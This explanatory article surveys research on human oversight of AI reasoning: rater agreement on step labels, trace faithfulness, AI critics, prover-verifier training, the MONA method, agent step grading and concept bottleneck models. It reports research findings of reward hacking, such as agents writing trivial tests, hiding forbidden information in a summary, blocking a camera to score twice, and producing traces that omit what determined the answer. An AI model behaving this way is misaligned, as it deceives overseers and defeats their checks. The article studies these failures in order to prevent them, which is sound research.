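Three people each choosing a step at random would all agree about 3% of the time on a flawed grade-school solution and about 1% of the time on a flawed Omni-MATH solution. The flawed Omni-MATH solutions are longer, so raters have more steps to disagree about. But agreement was also lower for Omni-MATH on sound solutions, where raters only had to agree that there was no mistake.

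These percentages leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded, mostly because too few experts agreed. With those included, the first three experts agreed on a little under half of all solutions, even though they could consult reference solutions.

People judge a model's answers more accurately when they know the subject. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Half the answers were right. Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they knew the solution and 47% of the time otherwise.

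A model's argument can still mislead experts. For another part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians answered 319 medical exam questions after reading GPT-4's reasoning. The researchers had chosen questions so that GPT-4's answer matched the official key only 20% of the time. The clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. One clinician answered every question, and nine others together gave a second set of answers, choosing GPT-4's answer about 54% of the time.

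Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because selecting questions on which GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key also selects questions where the key is wrong. The key also followed American practice, while most of the nine clinicians worked in Britain. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%), but the other nine didn't.

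### Finding planted errors

Researchers who plant an error in a solution can check raters' labels against a known answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) took correct GPT-5 solutions, which averaged about four steps, and inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into some of them. Fifty people recruited from university classes looked for the errors. Each saw one problem solved in six formats, three of which appear below.

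| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound solutions | Chosen as overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan first, then carry it out | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. Participants also most often named the series of smaller problems as best for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms. Each figure is based on at most 50 responses, so the differences in false alarms reflect only a few people's answers. Still, a developer who chose a format by asking raters which they liked could easily get less accurate labels.

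### Which steps influenced later ones

Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the final answer. Participants often disagreed (alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats). Without a measurement of which step actually led there most directly, we can't know whether any of them were right.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured the influence directly. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 grade-school problems, producing 30 traces, and the researchers treated each sentence as a step. They then did the following:

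1. They chose a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving the rest of the text before the target unchanged.
2. They had the same model write the target sentence again. It always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't cause a difference.
3. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning. A score of 2 or less out of 10 meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a score of 8 or more meant that it hadn't. The researchers left out the cases in between.
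4. They repeated this for other earlier sentences and other targets.

In symbols, let $T$ be the problem and the trace up to the target. An earlier sentence $a$ influences the target if

$$g(T \setminus a) \neq g(T)$$

where $g$ gives the sentence that the model writes next, $T \setminus a$ is the same text without $a$, and $\neq$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers checked 200 of the similarity judgements by hand and found them all accurate.

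Each test question showed the problem, the trace up to the target, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint. One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the right answer is the sentence stating the plan to break the problem down step by step. The restatement may make no difference because the model still has the distance from the problem itself.

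The 80 participants spoke English as a first language and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered 50 questions, with bonuses for the top scorers. Their average accuracy was 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a technical background or AI experience did no better, and neither did those who took longer.

Majority votes helped a little. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of them (40%), though the paper's abstract gives 42%. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21%, worse than guessing, for Qwen's.

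This is good evidence that people can't predict what happens when a sentence is deleted, but weaker evidence that they can't tell which steps an answer depends on, because the test measured changes to the next sentence, not the final answer. In another question, deleting "Okay, let's see" changed the next sentence from a question about whether the total was right to a statement of the total. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses the importance of information that the trace gives twice, because the model can use the other copy. When two continuations are almost equally probable, a trivial deletion can change which one the model produces.

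The problems were also very easy for these models, which may have been able to solve them without much of the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that the trace's role depends on the task's difficulty. But such roles are hard to label. The paper had two people relabel 500 of its cases, and they moved 86 of the 119 cases in one of its three categories to a different one.

### What this means for correctness labels

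Levy and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether a step was correct, so their result doesn't show that correctness labels are wrong. "3x + 7" is an error whether or not it influenced the next line. A developer who wants to choose the best-reasoned solution, or check a proof before publishing it, only needs to know whether the steps are correct.

The result matters more when developers use the labels to change how a model reasons. A rater might approve a step in which the model appears to check its work, believing that the check guided the answer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe this kind of error mathematically. Suppose behaviour has properties $\omega$, and the rater gives each a value $R_\omega$. If $\lambda_\omega$ is how far the behaviour really has the property and $\epsilon_\omega$ is how far the rater believes it does,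 then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega \qquad\qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

If a rater gives one point for a real check ($R = 1$) and believes the model made one ($\epsilon = 1$) when it didn't ($\lambda = 0$), the feedback is one point too high, and training then rewards the model for appearing to check.

Lang and Forré propose modelling what raters believe and treating their feedback as a judgment of the behaviour they believe they saw. In an early experiment they mention, evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew they believed this could still learn that they wanted the ball grasped. The paper is theoretical, and in practice the hard part would be finding out what raters believe. It is easier to ask them only whether the written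 step is correct, and to test the step's influence separately.

### Are ordinary traces readable and faithful?

Training on step labels can change how a model writes, so it helps to know what its traces are like before that training. Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each group judging eight answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces and answers, and other models wrote the summaries and arguments. DeepSeek had already trained R1 to write readably, which affected its traces somewhat.

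| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Participants rated R1's trace as the least helpful explanation. They preferred an argument that a different model wrote afterwards, even though it could not reliably show how R1 reached its answer. A feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

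In the paper's figures, traces made people accept more right answers but barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. This effect seems milder than the paper's description of traces as persuading people to accept answers whether or not they are right. It is still disappointing for anyone who wants raters to find errors. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they called the trace unhelpful.

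A readable trace may also omit what determined the answer. Palod and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) among the studies showing that models are not always faithful to their traces. A rater can't find what was omitted by reading more carefully, because it isn't in the text.

Longer traces are also harder to judge. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) studied long solutions by Qwen3-8B to logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems. In one trace, step 90 contradicts an assumption from step 66, so a rater who looked only at nearby lines could easily approve step 90. The paper's tool records what the model has established, which possibilities remain open, and which earlier result each step depends on. Annotators confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions the tool flagged, but only 9% of those flagged by a process reward model.

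Even with that record in front of them, annotators confirmed only 32% of the cases in which the tool reported that the model had given up on a workable approach too soon. The tool also relies on programs that work out what follows in each puzzle. Such programs would be hard to write for medical or policy advice.

### AI critics that help raters

An AI critic points out possible errors, and the rater decides whether they are real. Using a critic doesn't change the model that wrote the solution, so that model doesn't become less capable. Raters may still miss errors that the critic misses, or accept as real the errors it makes up.

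Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT extended this approach to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs so the developers had known errors for training the critic. These tasks were easier to check than the specialist arguments in *FindTheFlaws*, so the gain on summaries may not carry over to them.

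*The Open Proof Corpus* later gave expert judges a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was instructed not to give a verdict. Judges reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own and found no significant change in agreement after introducing the lists. This is reassuring about bias but casts some doubt on the benefit, because agreement should have risen if the lists had helped judges catch many errors they had been missing.

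A critic's verdict can be right even when its explanation is bad. Recchia and colleagues collected GPT-4's arguments for the correct verdict on 648 programs, and programmers found problems in 323 of those arguments. Newer critics are much better, but raters still need to check the reason as well as the verdict. People don't always agree on whether the reason is right. In *FLAWS* (2025), annotators judging errors that language models had identified in scientific papers disagreed on 32 of 285 cases (11%).

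A critic may mislead people less if it presents arguments on both sides. In Palod's experiment, people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when they saw both sides, compared with 58.0% when they saw only an argument in favour. They also accepted fewer right answers (67.7%, down from 74.0%), so part of the effect was greater caution. With about 100 wrong answers per group, the experiment is too small to measure the benefit precisely.

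### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a capable model (the prover) tries to convince a weaker one (the verifier) that an answer is right. Ideally, the prover always succeeds when the answer is right and never when it is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues describe how Kirchner and colleagues turned this into a training method in 2024. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, while a "sneaky" prover earned it for incorrect solutions that did. The verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. The sneaky prover exposed it to errors it would otherwise miss, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that a better verifier could still follow.

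On grade-school mathematics, this method produced solutions that were easier to check but modestly less accurate than those from training only for correct answers.

The method may not work as well on harder problems. Recchia and colleagues think solutions plausibly become harder for people to check as problems get harder, and warn that even the helpful prover might then start producing arguments that only sound convincing. They suggest testing for this with solutions in which experts have already marked the errors, because a rater's approval alone doesn't show whether an argument is clear or merely persuasive.

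## Grading an agent's plans, actions and subtask results

A rater can check a line of algebra against the line above it, but judging whether an agent should have sent an email or deleted a file is harder because it depends partly on what happens afterwards. A rater who waits to find out is giving outcome feedback, and by then it may be too late to undo the action. Raters therefore need a way to judge part of a job before they know how the job turns out.

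### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI tried this on a job that was too long for raters to check whole. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The procedure was as follows:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages, and the model summarises each one.
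2. The program joins neighbouring summaries into groups, and the model summarises each group.
3. This repeats until a single summary covers the whole book, usually after four rounds of summarising.
4. Raters work on one of these small tasks at a time. They either write a summary themselves or pick the better of two written by the model.
5. The team trains the model to imitate the raters' summaries, then trains a reward model on their choices and uses it for reinforcement learning.

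Each summary earned its own reward, and no reward passed from one summary to another.

This saved a lot of rater time. Raters took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long in total as one of the small tasks. Reading a single passage took them about two and a half minutes, followed by four minutes to write a summary or one and a half to compare two. The team estimated that in the time needed for 100,000 small labels, raters could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

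To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries. Models can now process a whole novel at once, but the method remains relevant to long tasks because raters still can't read a novel in a few minutes.

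The main weakness was that errors built up from one round to the next. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries from any of the smaller tasks. If each round kept an important fact 90% of the time, it would remain after four rounds only 66% of the time.

Raters made this worse by comparing each summary only with the text the model had received. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A later summary based on this one would deserve full marks for faithfully repeating the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred raters to consult the original text, but the models could not read enough text at once to do the same, and consulting it would have complicated the raters' work.

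Some failures can't be traced to any one summary. If a character's resentment grows through many small incidents, each incident may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even though the resentment is a major theme of the book. Raters agreed less about summaries when the text being summarised was less coherent, so poor summaries in early rounds made later labels less reliable. Training on tasks from the whole book worked no better than training on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them, and the team couldn't fully explain why.

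### Approving an action before seeing its results

Google DeepMind researchers later applied the same restriction on rewards to agents, to make them safer. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) aimed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action makes it easier to get an undeserved reward later. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it considers only the reward for the current action. An overseer provides the foresight by predicting how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

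Suppose an agent is in state $s_i$ at step $i$ and takes action $a_i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

which is the reward for this action plus the expected rewards for all later ones. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

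$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

For example, an agent has to write a program that decides whether a triangle has two equal sides. In step 1 it writes tests for the program, and in step 2 it writes the program and earns a reward for passing those tests. If every triangle in the tests has two equal sides, a program that always answers "true" will pass. Suppose the overseer somewhat prefers varied tests, and later rewards count in full:

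| Tests written in step 1 | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the program | Ordinary total for step 1 | MONA's total for step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some triangles with equal sides, some without | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Only triangles with equal sides | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the useless tests, even though the overseer marked them down, while MONA favours the varied ones. MONA still rewards the program in step 2 for passing the tests, but this reward no longer affects how the agent writes them.

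Ordinary training on step scores has the same problem, because it also credits each step with later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this trains a model to take steps that look good and also lead to high scores, including steps that cheat without the overseer noticing.

### What the MONA experiments found

The team tested this situation with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Another copy of the model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but deliberately not on whether they covered the problem. Both training methods used the same rewards, and the team ran each ten times. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent kept writing varied tests, because making step 2 easier earned it no extra reward in step 1.

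The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think the instruction affected what it tried during training.

In another experiment, ordinary training led a model to hide forbidden information in a summary it would later use to make a decision, but training with MONA did not.

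A third experiment used a grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earned a point for each block it pushed into the hole, but a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that first blocked the camera's view could push in both blocks and score twice. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, whereas the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, an agent sometimes had to look several steps ahead to complete the task. Even then, they found a planning distance that let it succeed without blocking the camera.

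A language model rather than a person gave approval in the first two experiments. In the third, the researchers calculated it from an agent that already behaved as intended. The results show that blocking later rewards can prevent this kind of cheating, but they don't show how well people can predict which actions will be useful.

Approval also has to be a prediction rather than an observed result. In one test, the team had a separate, frozen model finish the task and used the outcome as the approval. The agent learned to influence what the frozen model did, and the reward hacking returned. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out several automatic ways of producing step labels, including the continuation method of Math-Shepherd. A developer who uses MONA therefore can't use one of the cheapest substitutes for human labels.

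MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In step 2 of the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. The team discouraged this by penalising long programs. They advise choosing steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm.

### How capable could such an agent be?

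Steven Byrnes described essentially the same training method before the DeepMind paper did, in a post now titled *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. In his version, the overseer pauses the agent at a small fraction of its proposed steps and judges those proposals before anyone carries them out. Byrnes accepts that this would avoid rewarding harmful actions that nobody noticed. He mainly objects that a highly capable agent trained this way might achieve very little, because it would try only to make its next step look good to the overseer.

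In one of his examples, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be exactly the right question, but an overseer would need to know a lot about the design to see why. The overseer has to prefer this proposal to thousands of similar ones that wouldn't help, not just find it reasonable, because nothing else in the training favours the useful one. In the worst case, judging one step would mean redoing much of the project.

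Byrnes expects the agent to be especially bad at deciding what to find out, because an outsider can rarely follow how someone works through a hard problem. It would also miss good actions that people can't understand in advance. He and the DeepMind team both cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant.

Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would probably not have found that move. They think this limitation is worth accepting for systems far more capable than people, because a strange plan from such a system might be either brilliant or harmful. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

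For more ordinary work, they reply that judging a plan is easier than producing one. The agent can explain its proposal, and the overseer can spend far more effort during training than would be practical after deployment, for instance by commissioning research. They also prove that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. If approval instead measures how well the best possible policy would do, the agent will act optimally.

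The proofs don't apply to the aeroplane example, because they assume the overseer can value each action correctly. Explanations help when the overseer lacks context, but Byrnes expects them to gradually become manipulative, and the DeepMind team accepts that explanations make cheating within a step more likely.

A better reply is that many of the overseer's mistakes don't matter much. In the discussion of a blog post about MONA by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on "Menu", but can then approve going back and clicking on "Book". The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which seems safe and prevents silly errors. This works when the agent can undo its actions and their effects appear quickly, but a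 badly chosen bolt, for example, might not cause trouble until much later.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much an overseer has to know to judge one step of a long project. DeepMind's two-step tasks can't settle that question. The book summaries give some support to both sides. Raters judged small pieces quickly without reading the book, but the model still made mistakes because it lacked context. Byrnes says his argument assumes a particular kind of future AI and may not apply to language models.

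### Labelling the steps of real agent runs

Most people who label agents' steps do so after the run has finished, so they can see what each action led to. They first need to decide what a step is. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for agents that operate software through the screen, a step consists of a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each message from the agent, including any tool use, is one step. In the restaurant discussion, Shah suggests grouping perhaps a hundred clicks into a step, because a single click is often too small to judge usefully.

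Raters also need rules for detours and for what happens after a mistake. Fan and colleagues grade each step +1, 0 or −1, much like PRM800K's positive, neutral and negative labels, and give reasonable detours a 0. Like Yang and colleagues, they count every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. Fan and colleagues also stop counting steps as wrong when the agent moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

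The annotation tool described in Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* has a quicker default, the first-error method, which marks every step from the first mistake onwards as incorrect. The table applies both methods to an agent looking for a two-night hotel stay for under $200:

| Step | First-error method | Fan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for hotels on the right dates | Correct | +1 |
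| Opens a valid link, but the page is down | Correct | 0 |
| Misreads $180 a night as the price of the stay | Incorrect | −1 |
| Recommends the hotel as within budget | Incorrect | −1 |
| Notices the mistake and searches again | Incorrect | +1 |
| Finds a hotel that really is within budget | Incorrect | +1 |

As in mathematics, the first-error method penalises an agent that recovers from a mistake. Potato can also have raters label each step separately, with an optional neutral label. It then stores skipped steps separately from neutral ones, so a step nobody judged doesn't count as harmless.

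Neither method deals well with actions that the agent can't undo. If the agent had paid for a non-refundable room in the fourth step, Fan and colleagues' scale would still give that step −1, the same as a misread price. A developer would need to record how serious each error is and have someone approve payments, deletions and outgoing messages in advance.

Fan and colleagues also found that language models judging the runs had the most trouble labeling neutral, exploratory steps, because it often becomes clear only later whether a search was useful. This is some evidence for Byrnes's worry about judging what an agent should find out, although the judges here were models rather than people.

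### How well raters agree

Fan and colleagues collected 8,509 labels on 1,000 runs by five models. The tasks included web research and customer service. Two people with computing degrees labelled each run, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps. The reported kappa is 0.77, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. Their agreement is close to that between expert judges of whole mathematical proofs.

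For the harder tasks, however, the raters could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without the models' suggestions, their labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. The team concludes that the suggestions mostly made the work easier, but part of the drop in agreement could come from the original raters following the same suggestions. Under the rule about dependent steps, agreeing on one early mistake can also determine the labels of many later steps.

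Errors are rare in some datasets, which makes overall accuracy misleading. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports about 5,000 human step labels across 278 computer tasks, and only about 500 of those labels mark errors. A judge that approved every step would be right about 90% of the time but find no errors.

Judging a whole run isn't easy either. On the same tasks, which the researchers chose partly for their difficulty, a human expert scored 82.2 on whole-run verdicts. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of the expert's positive verdicts that were right and the share of actual positives the expert found. For another set of computer tasks, *OSReward* (2026) reports spending roughly 800 hours on whole-run verdicts, with three people labelling each run and further checks afterwards. So grading only success can still take many hours of human labelling.

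### What step labels add to a verdict on success

Failed runs contain many correct steps. In Fan and colleagues' data, the share of correct steps in failed runs ranged from about 26% for questions that required several searches to 64% for a set of tool-use tasks. In successful runs, between 4% and 14% of steps were wrong. Rewarding an agent only for success would therefore misgrade many steps.

Rewarding the share of correct steps would cause a different problem. The smallest agent in the study succeeded least often but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

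Fan and colleagues tested whether step labels help to choose between attempts at a task. They had several language models judge eight attempts at each of a set of research tasks. Each judge chose an attempt by its verdict on overall success, by the share of steps it labelled +1, or by first looking for success and then comparing the steps. The table shows how often the chosen attempt succeeded.

| Judge | Success verdict | Share of good steps | Both |
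|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Using step labels and the success verdict together beat using the verdict alone for every judge, but the test was small. The percentages correspond to 53 tasks, so the gains range from one extra task to eight. For the three strongest judges, step labels alone did slightly worse than the success verdict alone. Majority voting got 49.1%, which matched or beat three of the judges using only the success verdict.

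When judges graded each step independently instead of applying the rule about dependent steps, scores fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rule may help only judges that can follow how one mistake leads to another.

The judges in this comparison followed written instructions and were not trained on the human labels. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used labels on 800 runs to train a model to grade steps, and its accuracy on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. They did not train an agent with its grades, so the study doesn't show whether human step labels would produce a better agent than rewards for success alone.

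## Training a model to use concepts that people have named

A developer can try to ensure that what people check affects the output by building a network with a concept bottleneck. This is a layer in which each unit stands for one concept that people have labelled, and information can reach the output only through that layer.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to use named concepts in two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

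### How a concept bottleneck works

The first part of the network, $g$, predicts the concepts from an input $x$. The second part, $f$, predicts the output from those concepts, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. To convert an ordinary network, a developer resizes one of its layers to have one unit per concept and trains those units to match people's labels. There are three ways to do the training:

- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict people's concept labels, and $f$ learns to predict the output from those same labels. The two parts only meet after training.
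- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the concepts that $g$ predicts, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the output error on example $i$, and $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the network can use the concept layer for almost anything that helps it predict the output.

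People can then correct a concept while the model is in use. Suppose a network estimates the chance of severe arthritis from three concepts, one of which is the presence of a bone spur. It multiplies each concept's value by a weight, adds the results to a starting value of −3, and converts the total $s$ into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A radiologist notices that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets that concept's value to 0.

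| | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint space | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bone spur | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Calcification | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Starting value | | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Chance of severe arthritis | | | 80% | 27% |

The correction changes only this patient's prediction. The network's weights stay the same, so it may make the same mistake on the next X-ray unless the developer adds the correction to the training labels and retrains the network.

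### Results on X-rays and birds

The table compares the three kinds of training with an ordinary network. Knee grades run from 0 to 3, and their error is the root mean square error.

| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

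The last figure comes from probes, small classifiers that the team trained to read the concepts off the ordinary network's activations.

The bottleneck didn't make knee grading less accurate, but knee grading was a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. With birds, joint training lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and the other two methods lowered it by more than six.

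On the X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. But each X-ray needed eleven labels instead of one, so the bottleneck needed almost three times as many labels in total. Using the bottleneck makes sense if X-rays are hard to obtain, or if a doctor is already looking at each one and can add the concepts quickly.

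Concepts also helped when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training, then switched the scenery for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 63% of the time, compared with 48–50% for the bottlenecks.

To test corrections, the team replaced predicted concepts with the labels stored in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck did best when the team corrected all ten, probably because its second part had learned from true concept labels. For a joint bottleneck with a very low $\lambda$ of 0.01, corrections made the predicted knee grades slightly less accurate.

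No radiologist took part in these tests. Because the stored knee labels mostly came from a single radiologist, the results suggest that a radiologist and a model could do better together than either alone, but showing this would take a study with real users. The bird results depend on more optimistic assumptions, namely that people never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

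### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept's value can contain more information than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s, so the right value for both was always "no". A second network then predicted whether each digit was odd or even from the first network's predicted values alone. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without leakage.

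The values were probabilities that varied with how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. The second network could use these small differences to tell other digits apart. The team had trained the concepts before introducing the odd-or-even task, so leakage doesn't require joint training.

Leakage makes explanations misleading. If a high value for "bone spur" also reflects bone density, a large weight on that unit doesn't show how much bone spurs matter. Leakage can also cause corrections to make predictions worse, because a radiologist who overwrites the value erases the information about density. This could explain why corrections worsened the predictions of the joint bottleneck with a low $\lambda$.

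Leakage is hard to notice because the output can still be accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises photographs of men partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper measures leakage by comparing how well the learned concepts and the concepts' true labels predict the output. The comparison starts with the concepts least related to the output and adds the others one by one. If the learned concepts predict the output better than the true labels do at any step, they must contain extra information.

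The simplest remedy is to round each concept to "yes" or "no" before the second part of the network receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that this removed the leakage on small artificial datasets. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that rounded concepts can't leak, by definition, if the network learns them separately from the task. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about the input, since ten of them can form 1,024 different patterns.

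Newer designs still differ in how much they leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares its own model with a "label-free" one, whose concepts come from other AI models instead of from people. In a test of whether accuracy falls to chance when the concepts are shuffled, the paper's model showed no sign of leakage, while the label-free model leaked strongly through its continuous concept values.

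### When a concept is missing

People rarely know every concept that matters. Mahinpei and colleagues studied this problem with an artificial task in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present. They gave the network labels for only two of the concepts. When exactly one of those two is present, the answer depends on the third. A network that used only the two true labels had an AUC of 0.875, the best possible with two labels, meaning that it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time.

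A jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999. It had stored information about the missing concept in the two labelled units. The researchers then added a spare, unlabelled unit, hoping it would hold the missing concept. It didn't do so reliably, and the labelled units still carried extra information.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is useful when the set of concepts is incomplete, because relying only on those concepts can make a model much less accurate. Leakage may be acceptable if the developer only cares about accuracy, but not if people are supposed to check the concepts, because they can't correct a concept that has no name.

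Mahinpei's team suggests using leakage to check the list of concepts. If a model does much better with concept probabilities than with rounded values, the list probably needs improving, and experts can try to find out what is missing.

### Raters who are wrong or unsure

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping some concept labels in the bird dataset before training. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers corrected every concept at test time.

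| Labels flipped | Species identified correctly | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | about 58% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 30% | about 23% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the network still predicted 85% of concepts correctly. But the errors were concentrated in about a quarter of the concepts, which it got right only 40% of the time. These were often the most informative concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction all belonged to this group.

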